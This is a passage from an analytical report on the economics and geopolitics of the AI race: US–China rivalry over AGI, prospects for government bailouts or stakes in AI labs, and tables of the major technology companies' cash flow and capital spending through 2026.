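Officials have also brought their beliefs to the labs. Chhabra left government and became Anthropic's head of national security. In his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he said that the Biden administration, where he had worked on this subject, had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

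Sullivan's reasons for worrying about China have little to do with AGI. On the podcast he mentioned subsidised exports that undercut American workers, malware that China had placed in American water and power systems, and what he called the largest peacetime military build-up in history. He also mentioned China's pressure on the National Basketball Association in 2019 over a team manager's comment about Hong Kong. He treated AGI within a few years as a "distinct possibility" that he had to plan for. He doesn't expect the rivalry to end with one side simply winning, but he said he wanted the US to develop AGI first.

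Officials seem to have had adequate reasons of their own for restricting chips, which they did against the wishes of some powerful companies. The lobbying account is more convincing for copyright and state safety laws, where the link to national security is weak and the companies obviously benefit.

### Do China's leaders want AGI first?

The case for an American race assumes that China is racing too. Chhabra told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. His best evidence is a speech Xi Jinping gave to senior party officials in April 2025. Xi admitted that China was short of "key core technologies" and urged the officials to "firmly seize the initiative" in AI. The Chinese government has also put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI.

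But Xi's remarks would suit almost any important technology, and Chhabra works for a company that wants tighter controls. China's main current AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for AGI. Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, which made many countries richer without giving any one of them permanent control. The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

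An Astral Codex Ten post describes China's approach as "fast follow". China accepts being a year or two behind in models while it spends perhaps a decade catching up in chips, and meanwhile tries to put AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the US. Because this would be a terrible plan for anyone who expected an intelligence explosion, the post infers that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence. Its description comes largely from private conversations but is consistent with the published plans.

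China may have had no choice, which weakens this inference. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while OpenAI raised around 60 times as much in March 2026 alone. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for labs with so few chips and so little capital. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips might also promote applications for now. China's behavior if it had plentiful chips would be much better evidence.

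Chinese labs are also a partial test of whether developers keep competing when resources are scarce. They have kept competing, and Anthropic thinks their best models are several months or more behind American ones. It attributes this to talented researchers, smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation. The last three depend on American companies continuing to spend. Scarcity seems to have made these labs followers without making them quit, but it's unclear how they would fare if the leaders also ran short of money.

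China's government therefore probably cares more about wide use of AI than about reaching AGI first, though some Chinese founders sound much like American ones. Even if American officials are wrong about Beijing's aims, their belief can make the US race, and it may also change those aims. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

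### What a market crash would change

Fear of China doesn't depend on share prices. The Biden administration imposed the chip controls during the Nasdaq's worst year since 2008, and Trump loosened them during an investment boom. A fall in share prices also wouldn't force the government to drop the controls, because they cost it little. Astral Codex Ten puts the Commerce Department's budget for work on chips at about $50 million a year.

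A crash might even strengthen the fear of losing to China. Anthropic counts America's "colossal capital advantage" among the reasons the United States can stay ahead. If that advantage shrank, American labs would have a better case than they do now for telling the government that China was about to catch up. This would give officials a reason to want the labs to keep going, but it would help the labs buy chips only if the government also provided the money.

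If rising interest rates caused the crash, officials would have no new reason to doubt that AGI was close. But if investors left because AI had stopped improving or wasn't useful enough, officials might draw the same conclusion about AI, and the Brookings argument for selling chips would become stronger. Older worries about Chinese malware and military power would remain, but addressing them would not require anyone to build AGI by 2028.

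Diplomacy could also weaken the fear. The Biden administration began talks with China about AI risks, though Amodei told ChinaTalk he understood that the Chinese side hadn't shown much interest. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the White House announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, a small sign that the two governments may still have different technologies in mind. Within days, Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

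The two positions are compatible, because a channel for discussing accidents doesn't limit how fast anyone builds. Talks could help most by persuading each government that the other isn't trying to dominate it. Revealing how close the two countries are in capability might, on its own, do harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take more risks when they can see each other's capability, but fewer when they care less about losing.

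## Whether governments could replace private investors

If private investors withdrew, US officials who fear that China will build AGI first would have a reason to pay American labs to continue. So far the US government has paid them very little. Even Stargate, which Trump announced at the White House on 21 January 2025, relied mainly on private finance. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump offered to help them get electricity quickly but promised no federal money.

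### What governments already pay for

States can support AI development in at least six ways, and there are recent examples of each:

| Method | Example | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and public computing | The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to give scientists AI tools and computing power | Over $320 million announced in December 2025 |
| Purchase contracts | Pentagon agreements of 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $200 million each |
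| Loans and loan guarantees | An Energy Department loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft will buy | $1 billion |
| Tax relief | Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres | $928 million in the 2023 financial year |
| Buying shares | The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion |
| Foreign state funds | The purchase of Aligned Data Centers by MGX and several private partners | About $40 billion, of which MGX pays only part |

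The five American examples come to about $12 billion, roughly three months of OpenAI's cash burn in 2026. Hardly any of it went to frontier labs. Only the Pentagon agreements pay them directly, and the full $200 million from OpenAI's agreement would cover less than two days of its cash burn.

The Intel deal was also less generous than it looks, because Intel gave up nearly 10% of its shares largely for money it was already expecting. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion came from grants the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and the other $3.2 billion came from an existing programme called Secure Enclave.

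Intel's board seems to have had little choice. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers from a shareholder lawsuit in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A lab that depended on the state could expect similar treatment. Officials might use that power to make the lab speed up or slow down.

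The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies for about $10 billion in total, most of it in Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It did this without asking Congress, so it could use only money that Congress had already approved for other purposes.

Foreign states have fewer legal obstacles and sometimes more cash. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and reportedly hopes to manage $100 billion or more. The European Union plans to put €20 billion into large AI computing centres. Gulf funds may keep investing when ordinary investors stop, because their governments also want access to chips and a place in the industry. But the funds already own a lot of technology shares, so a crash would make them poorer too.

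### The "backstop" dispute

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government could help finance the company's chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop", meaning a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Such a promise makes loans cheaper and persuades lenders to finance a larger share of the cost, and taxpayers pay only if the borrower defaults.

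Friar withdrew the word within hours. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. If its bets went wrong, he said, "the market, not the government, will deal with it" (The Decoder, *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised no federal bailout for AI. He said the US had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place.

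Altman's denial covered only guarantees for OpenAI's own buildings; he thought guarantees for chip factories might be reasonable. OpenAI had recently written to the White House asking for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand America's industrial capacity. It also wanted the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. Even without a guarantee, that credit would be worth $35 billion to whoever built a $100 billion data centre project.

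Friar's remark is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than the denials that followed, since it embarrassed the company and she had no obvious reason to invent it. But it doesn't show that OpenAI was in trouble, because private money was plentiful in November 2025 and any company would like to borrow more cheaply.

### Proposals in 2026

The best-known proposals of 2026 would give the public a share of AI companies without giving the companies any money. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested handing the US government 5% of OpenAI, a stake worth nearly $43 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026). Altman wants rival developers to contribute the same percentage to a public fund, which would probably need an act of Congress, as SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* notes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants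 a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies' shares, which would also come with voting rights and board seats.

Altman says a public stake is the best way to share the benefits of AI. It might also work as insurance for OpenAI, which would give up 5% of its shares while they were valuable in return for a better chance of help later. A government that owned $43 billion of the company would lose that money if it failed, and The Decoder points out that this would give the government a direct reason to step in. By contrast, Sanders' version would give the government board seats at every large lab, which it could use to tell them all to slow down.

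Trump has also talked about the government buying part of Nvidia. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes the idea. Nvidia is extremely profitable and doesn't need the money. If the government bought existing shares, its payment would go to the sellers rather than to building data centres.

Trump's recent treatment of Nvidia is better evidence of what he would do in a crash. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was back 11 days later, after Trump personally lobbied the board. The Hindustan Times column *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last* treats this as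 a bailout, although it cost taxpayers nothing. It quotes Trump as saying "It's touch. It's feel" about how he decides when to rescue a company.

According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump regards AI as "an engine for the American stock market" as well as a contest with other countries. A government rescue meant to support share prices would start with the companies that matter most to the market, such as Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit only indirectly, unless they had gone public by then.

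The government can also help without paying anyone. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026), published in The Nation, uses the term "covert bailout" for looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. It applies the term to a bill the Senate passed in November that would make it easier to build data centres and power lines. It also mentions the US financial regulator's decision to exempt some data centre debt from its usual requirements. "Bailout" seems too strong a word for a permitting law, which would help a company build only if it already had the money. The debt exemption could matter more if capital became scarce, because it widens the group of investors who might lend.

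### What the new Congress changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Many of them had already promised not to rescue AI companies. Five days before the election, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution that opposes emergency lending and injections of capital for insolvent AI companies and would send federal help to workers and pension holders instead (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026).

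The resolution (Casar, 2026) has no legal force because it only expresses "the sense of the House", and it will lapse when the current Congress ends. Maxine Waters's co-sponsorship matters more, since Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, expects her to chair the House committee that oversees financial rescues. Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

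Republicans may not be eager to pay either. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, attacks a bailout from the right and compares it with the bank rescues that led to the Tea Party. Members of Congress also saw that the colleagues who had most strongly supported faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats, according to an analysis cited by Edwards (2026) in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*.

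A large direct rescue before 2029 therefore looks much less likely than it did in October, because it would need new money, which Democrats can refuse to provide. But they can't stop Trump from using powers he already has, because he could veto any bill limiting them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Energy Department can still lend to power companies, the Pentagon can sign contracts, and Trump can pressure a company's board.

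The Federal Reserve also has emergency lending powers, but since 2010 the law has barred it from using them to rescue a single company or to lend to an insolvent one. In 2020 it bought the bonds of many large companies. A similar programme could help Amazon or Oracle, but a lab that loses tens of billions of dollars a year would struggle to qualify.

Promises not to rescue anyone are also harder to keep once a crisis begins. In September 2008 the Democratic-controlled House voted down a $700 billion rescue for the financial system. Shares fell sharply that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. An AI crash that badly damaged pensions and banks might change lawmakers' minds just as quickly, although the money would probably go to the banks first.

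### How much the state could cover

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX may spend as much as $828 billion between them on capital projects in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, compares this with the roughly $1 trillion that the US spends on defence. The table compares it with all federal research, military and civilian, and with two famous state projects, taking US GDP in 2026 as about $32 trillion:

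| Spending in one year | Share of US GDP | Amount in 2026, or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the five companies | 2.6% | $828 billion |
| All federal research and development | 0.6% | About $200 billion |
| The Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | About $128 billion |
| The Apollo programme at its peak | 0.4% | About $128 billion |
| OpenAI's cash burn | 0.14% | About $45 billion |
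| US government stakes in 41 companies (total) | 0.03% | About $10 billion |

Relative to US output, five companies are spending more than six times as much on data centres and other projects as the government spent on Apollo in its most expensive year. A government AI programme of Apollo's relative size would replace about 15% of that spending. To pay for it out of the existing research budget, Congress would have to stop nearly two-thirds of federal research.

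But the government wouldn't need to replace all $828 billion, because most of these companies earn a great deal themselves. The money most at risk is what investors give to start-ups. With $128 billion a year, the government could cover OpenAI's 2026 cash burn almost three times over, and could probably keep two or three labs at the frontier as long as others still built the data centres.

An Apollo-sized programme might not be able to replace private investors for long. If OpenAI's compute budget tripled in 2027, as it roughly did in 2026, its computing would cost about $150 billion, more than the whole programme. The US government already borrows close to $2 trillion a year, so it could raise such sums if Congress wanted it to, but keeping up with the labs' growth would mean asking voters for a much larger sum each year than the year before.

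### What the money would buy

The effect of government funding on the race would depend on whether the government rescued existing firms, combined them into one national project, or only bought what the armed forces needed.

A rescue would keep the most labs in business, though perhaps not at their present pace. Governments that rescue a company usually pay its debts and then shrink it. When the US government saved General Motors in 2009, the company closed factories and dropped several brands. A rescued lab might likewise keep serving customers but cancel its next large training run. The expectation of a rescue could speed up the race more than the rescue itself, because lenders who think the government will repay them have little reason to hold a lab back.

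Sacks's remark suggests that officials might not rescue every lab. If the aim is for some American company to stay ahead of China, the government can let OpenAI fail while Google continues. The labs' founders have mostly believed that it matters a great deal which company wins, but a government that doesn't care which American company wins would accept far fewer competing labs than there are now.

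A national project would leave only one American developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means less risk, and in Gan's model, going from three labs to two adds about ten months to the climb. Neither result applies easily to a national project, because the remaining American team would have all the labs' chips and would still be racing against China. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, yet it tested a bomb within three years of the Army taking charge.

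The price of buying the labs would be a serious obstacle. At their 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would together cost about $1.8 trillion, or 14 years of an Apollo-sized budget. They would be much cheaper after a crash, which is when the government would be most likely to consider buying them. Officials could instead leave the companies in private hands and use emergency powers to direct their work, but the companies would still need money for chips.

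Military purchases would require the least change in Washington, though they would probably affect the labs most. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year, mostly for drones. Even if all of that money went to frontier labs, it would cover less than a third of OpenAI's cash burn. Some labs would shrink into defence contractors and others would close. Progress towards AGI would slow, while work on cyberattacks and intelligence analysis might continue at its current pace.

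This last outcome seems most likely under the new Congress, perhaps along with looser rules and more loans for power plants. It requires no new law, and the armed forces have their own reasons to buy.

### Apollo's shrinking budget

Apollo is a useful test of how long a government will pay to win a race. President Kennedy's motive is unusually clear because he recorded his own meetings. In November 1962 he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the US should be spending this kind of money only to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, "because I'm not that interested in space." Less than a year later, he proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together.

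Apollo's budget peaked at about $2.97 billion in the 1966 financial year. By the 1969 financial year, which ended three weeks before the first landing, it had fallen to about $2.03 billion, a drop of 32% before adjusting for inflation. The US was still worried about the Soviet Union, and in 1968 the CIA warned that a Soviet crew might fly around the Moon first. But the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for the same money.

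Much of the decline was also planned. NASA had already built its launch sites and designed its rockets, so it could meet Kennedy's deadline on a smaller budget. A lab that had already built its data centres might do the same. The cuts to later missions are more revealing. In August 1968, almost a year before the Moon landing, NASA stopped producing Saturn V rockets, and it later cancelled the last three planned missions.

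Apollo therefore suggests that a government will pay to reach a nearby and clearly defined goal, but may cut spending before reaching it. AGI is a worse candidate for this kind of support because it has no agreed definition, and because each generation of models has cost more than the last, so labs have not reached a point where the most expensive work is behind them.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample. By the end of 1944, Allied scientists had found evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, which removed the original reason for the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for this reason, but almost everyone else stayed, and the US went on building nuclear weapons for decades. Generals wanted more bombs every year because, unlike a completed Moon landing, the weapons had continuing military use. If AI is that useful to the armed forces, governments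 could keep funding it even after private investors leave and people stop believing that anyone is about to win.

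## Large technology companies pay from their own earnings, 2023–2026

If private investors withdrew, the biggest technology companies would need much less help from governments than the labs would. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle earn most of what they spend, so they can build data centres with revenue from adverts, software and cloud computing, whereas a start-up needs outside funding.

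### Cash, reserves and votes

Managers decide how to spend a company's operating cash flow and reserves. Shareholders who disagree can sell their shares or try to replace the directors, but managers don't need their approval for each data centre. Meta held $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, enough for about seven months of investment at that quarter's rate (Meta, 2026).

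Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet also can't replace the directors without the founders' agreement. Zuckerberg still has a majority of Meta's votes, and Page and Brin together had just over half of Alphabet's in 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each.

Founders' voting control can't be the main reason for the spending, though. Amazon has no shares with extra votes, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, owns less than a tenth of the company, yet Amazon plans to invest more in 2026 than any of the others. Even a founder with voting control has to find lenders or buyers for new shares once the company has used up its earnings and reserves, just as a start-up does.

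### What the executives say

On Alphabet's earnings call of 23 July 2024, Pichai told analysts that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing" in AI. He added that if Google built too much, it could use the surplus elsewhere in its business. That reasoning would hold even if several companies shared the market, so it doesn't require a winner-take-all belief.

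Zuckerberg went further on the technology podcast Access in September 2025. He said it would be "very unfortunate" to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought the greater risk for Meta was building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived. A chief executive gains little by telling shareholders that he might waste their money, so this is somewhat better evidence of belief than the usual talk of a huge prize. However, Meta was also trying to hire the best AI researchers that year, and they might prefer a boss who sounded determined to win. He also described losing a leading position in an important technology, which is far less extreme than a rival dominating the world.

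The most extreme remark comes second-hand from the investor Gavin Baker, who said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had repeatedly told people inside Google he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. Page hadn't run Alphabet since 2019, though he still held his voting shares, and Baker's firm invests in technology companies. Alphabet didn't behave that way in 2024. It spent about $62 billion on share buybacks, more than its $52.5 billion in capital expenditure, and began paying a dividend.

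By 2026 Alphabet was selling shares instead. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from share sales between July and September and borrowed another $28.7 billion. This is closer to what Page supposedly said, but Alphabet made $26 billion in profit that quarter, so it wasn't risking bankruptcy.

### Orders for cloud computing

Four of the five companies rent out computers, and customers want more than the companies can supply. The table shows each company's cloud revenue in its latest quarter and its backlog, the value of signed contracts the company hasn't yet fulfilled.

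| | Cloud revenue, latest quarter | Growth in a year | Backlog | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion | Over 100% |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $677 billion | 73% |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | $30.7 billion | 103% | $561 billion | 262% |
| Oracle (cloud infrastructure) | $7.4 billion | 121% | $664 billion | 46% |

The backlogs aren't strictly comparable, since Microsoft's and Oracle's include other products, but together they total about $2.5 trillion, more than three years of these four companies' investment at the rate planned for 2026. A company with that many orders would build data centres even if its managers thought AGI was impossible. The business is also profitable. AWS earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter (Amazon, 2026), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecast growth of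 over 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Some of this demand comes from the race itself. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' guide, says much of Oracle's backlog depends on a few AI customers such as OpenAI and Meta. Oracle's managers can treat these contracts as ordinary business, but OpenAI signed its own partly because of what its founders believe about AGI. Amazon seems less dependent on a few labs, since Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* describes its orders as coming from a wide mix of customers.

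Meta is the most informative case because it builds mainly for itself and has no cloud business comparable to those of the other four. It still reports ordinary returns. Meta says AI already brings in substantial extra advertising revenue by improving its recommendations, and its total revenue rose 26% in a year. But it also says its investments in Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds its frontier models, will take longer to pay off.

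Meta has also been protecting AI while cutting other spending, one of the signs of racing suggested at the start. Its quarterly capital expenditure rose 80% from a year earlier, while its staff shrank by 15% (Meta, 2025, for the earlier figures). It spent $3.16 billion on share buybacks in the third quarter of 2025, but its results for the same quarter of 2026 list only dividends. It also plans to shift money to AI from Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division. A company that only expected AI to improve its adverts might do all this too, although it would have less reason to pay for its own frontier model.

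Microsoft behaves most like an ordinary cloud company. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has been offering businesses cheaper models as their AI bills grow, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, a Reuters report of October 2026. Microsoft's capital expenditure for the quarter, including leases, was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of $50 billion, and the company said some capacity it had ordered from other companies arrived late. A shortage of money evidently did not limit its spending, since Microsoft had cash left over and repaid $4.85 billion of debt, as ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* notes.

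Fear of losing customers is enough to explain most of this investment. *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* (2026), another German investors' article, calls it a prisoner's dilemma, because any company that invested less would lose market share to the rest. The BIS model described earlier leads to a similar conclusion without reference to AGI. The winner-take-all belief may increase spending at Meta and Alphabet, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

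### When spending overtook earnings

The next table covers the five companies from 2023, when they could still easily pay for their data centres, to the third quarter of 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the annual figures come from the companies' filings. Microsoft's financial year ends in June. Oracle's ends in May, and its latest quarter covers June to August.

| | | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
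|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Operating cash flow | 101.7 | 125.3 | 164.7 | 42.3 |
| | Capital expenditure | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| | Free cash flow | 69.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | Operating cash flow | 84.9 | 115.9 | 139.5 | About 42 |
| | Capital expenditure | 52.7 | 83.0 | 131.8 | 77.3 |
| | Free cash flow | 32.2 | 32.9 | 7.7 | About −35 |
| Meta | Operating cash flow | 71.1 | 91.3 | 115.8 | 32.8 |
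| | Capital expenditure | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 34.9 |
| | Free cash flow | 43.0 | 52.1 | 43.6 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Operating cash flow | 87.6 | 118.5 | 136.2 | 58 |
| | Capital expenditure | 28.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 | About 39 |
| | Free cash flow | 59.5 | 74.1 | 71.6 | 18.6 |
| Oracle | Operating cash flow | 17.2 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 23.1 |
| | Capital expenditure | 8.7 | 6.9 | 21.2 | 28.5 |
| | Free cash flow | 8.5 | 11.8 | −0.4 | −5.4 |

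Some of these figures depend on definitions. Meta's capital expenditure includes lease payments, while Microsoft's excludes leases, so it is lower than the company's headline figure of $45.2 billion. Amazon reports annual free cash flow a few billion dollars higher than the figure in the table because it subtracts incentives and the proceeds of some sales from its spending. Amazon's operating cash flow for the latest quarter is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other four companies' operating cash flow from a published total. Excluding Meta's lease payments, the four largest companies' 2025 spending adds up to $357.5 billion, the same as the total from the data provider Fiscal.ai in *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*.

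The five companies spent about 41% of their operating cash flow on capital projects in 2023, 48% in 2024, 66% in 2025 and 116% in the latest quarter. The share rose because investment grew much faster than cash flow, not because cash flow collapsed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in the year to June 2026, up from $136 billion the year before.

Alphabet's free cash flow fell especially quickly. The company generated over $48 billion from its operations in the third quarter of 2025, according to Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025). That was about twice what it invested. A year later its revenue was 25% higher but its operating cash flow was lower. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, another Reuters report, says Alphabet had negative free cash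 flow in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company.

### Racing on earnings alone

PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds up the latest quarter for the same five companies. They spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, which was $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its own spending. Without outside finance or reserves, the five could therefore have spent:

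230.4 − 31.8 = $198.6 billion

That is a cut of about 14%. The companies would still have invested nearly twice the $105.8 billion they had spent a year earlier.

But this calculation treats Microsoft's $18.6 billion surplus as available to its rivals. If each company could spend no more than its own operating cash flow, the other four would have to cut $50.4 billion between them. The five companies' total spending would fall by 22% to about $180 billion, which would still be 70% higher than a year earlier. Amazon would have to cut by about 45%, Oracle and Alphabet by nearly a fifth each, and Meta by 6%.

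Alphabet and Meta could keep training frontier models despite such cuts. A training run that cost $1 billion, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would take less than 3% of Alphabet's operating cash flow for one quarter. The companies also calculate operating cash flow after paying their researchers, so the estimate doesn't assume layoffs. Labs that rent computers could suffer more. If Amazon halved its building programme, for example, Anthropic might have to wait longer for the capacity Amazon has agreed to provide.

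The effect would also grow with time. At the past year's rate of growth, a cut to $180 billion a quarter would return the five companies' spending to its level only about four months earlier. But afterwards they could increase investment only as fast as their operating cash flow grew. In 2025 that cash flow rose 23%, while their capital expenditure rose 69%. The companies could keep racing, but the compute they added each year would grow much more slowly than it has recently.

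### What the estimate leaves out

Companies can't put every dollar of operating cash flow into data centres. Meta paid $1.36 billion in dividends in the latest quarter, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle pay dividends too. They could suspend these payments, though shareholders would take a suspension as a sign of distress.

The estimate already accounts for interest, because American companies normally deduct it before they report operating cash flow. The interest bill is growing. Amazon's rose from $538 million to $1.7 billion a quarter within a year, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). The estimate doesn't account for loan repayments, which would reduce the money left for investment. A company that couldn't borrow would have to repay old loans as they fell due instead of replacing them with new ones.

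Some of the operating cash flow is investors' money that has passed through AI labs. OpenAI alone is expected to burn about $11 billion a quarter in 2026. If all of that went to these cloud companies and then disappeared along with the investors, the companies could still pay a few billion dollars in dividends and invest perhaps $165 billion a quarter, 28% less than they did. This rough estimate may overstate the drop, because some of OpenAI's money goes elsewhere and Microsoft could absorb part of the loss from its surplus. It may also understate the drop, because other customers depend on investors too.

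Oracle's earnings are the least reliable guide to what it could spend without outside money. Oracle (2026) reported that its quarterly operating cash flow rose 184% in a year to $23 billion. But according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*, customers' prepayments covered $11.36 billion of its capital expenditure. If Oracle counts prepayments as operating cash flow, as companies normally do, about half of that cash flow was payment for computing it had not yet provided. Customers who rely on investors would struggle to keep prepaying if capital became scarce.

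The estimate may also be too high because of taxes. According to Expansión, a US law of July 2025 raised Alphabet's operating cash flow by letting companies deduct research costs immediately and write off new equipment faster. Since some of these deductions depend on buying equipment, a company that stopped buying it would pay more tax and have less cash than estimated.

Reserves would help for a while, but legal payments could use up much of Meta's. The company has agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by American states about social media and teenagers' mental health. A New Mexico judge has also ordered it to pay $25 billion in another case, according to Sözcü's *Meta’nın kârı beklentinin yüzde 50 altında kaldı* (2026). Paying both in full would take more than half of its $82 billion in reserves.

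### After the shares fell

Investors reacted badly to most of the October results, despite the growth in cloud revenue. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in a day, erasing about $500 billion of its market value, and Amazon's fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose. These falls were part of a wider decline in technology shares that autumn.

Most of the companies still planned to spend more:

| | Planned capital expenditure in 2026 | Plans for 2027 and after |
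|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | A further substantial increase |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | A significant increase |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion, down from $175 billion | Positive free cash flow for the year to June 2027 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion, up from $130–145 billion | "Investing aggressively" |
| Oracle | $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027 | Spending peaks in that year and the next |

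EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the 2026 plans for the first four companies. Microsoft's reduction looks like a result of the late deliveries, since the company said its underlying plans hadn't changed. Alphabet didn't give a number for 2027, but *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* cites a CNBC report of more than $300 billion. At the third quarter's rate, Alphabet's operations would generate about $169 billion in a year, so it would need another $131 billion from elsewhere. The 14% estimate covers a single quarter and would then badly understate how much the companies depended on outside money.

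Meta responded very differently in 2026 than in 2022, when it cut its investment plan two weeks after its shares fell. On 21 October 2026 it announced a new class of non-voting shares, Class C, to raise money and pay staff. Five days later it announced a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares over the following months, according to The Business Times' *AI giants' funding ambitions test Wall Street's appetite for risk* (2026). By 28 October its shares had fallen more than 11%.

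Analysts expect Meta to invest $225–250 billion in 2027. At the third quarter's rate, its operations would generate about $131 billion in cash that year, leaving a gap of $94–119 billion that the planned share sales would roughly cover. Meta's board committee said the new shares would help the company "remain a leader among fierce competition", which suggests Meta is raising the money to keep up with rivals as well as to serve its existing business.

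The Class C shares also protect Zuckerberg's control. Meta will give shareholders one Class C share for each share they own. Sözcü reports that a proposed California tax on billionaires might force Zuckerberg to sell shares, which could reduce his share of the votes to about 53% or lower. He could instead pay the tax by selling Class C shares, which carry no votes. But buyers can still refuse to pay the price Meta wants. After an 11% fall in the share price, Meta has to issue about 12% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders, including Zuckerberg, with a smaller part of the company's profits.

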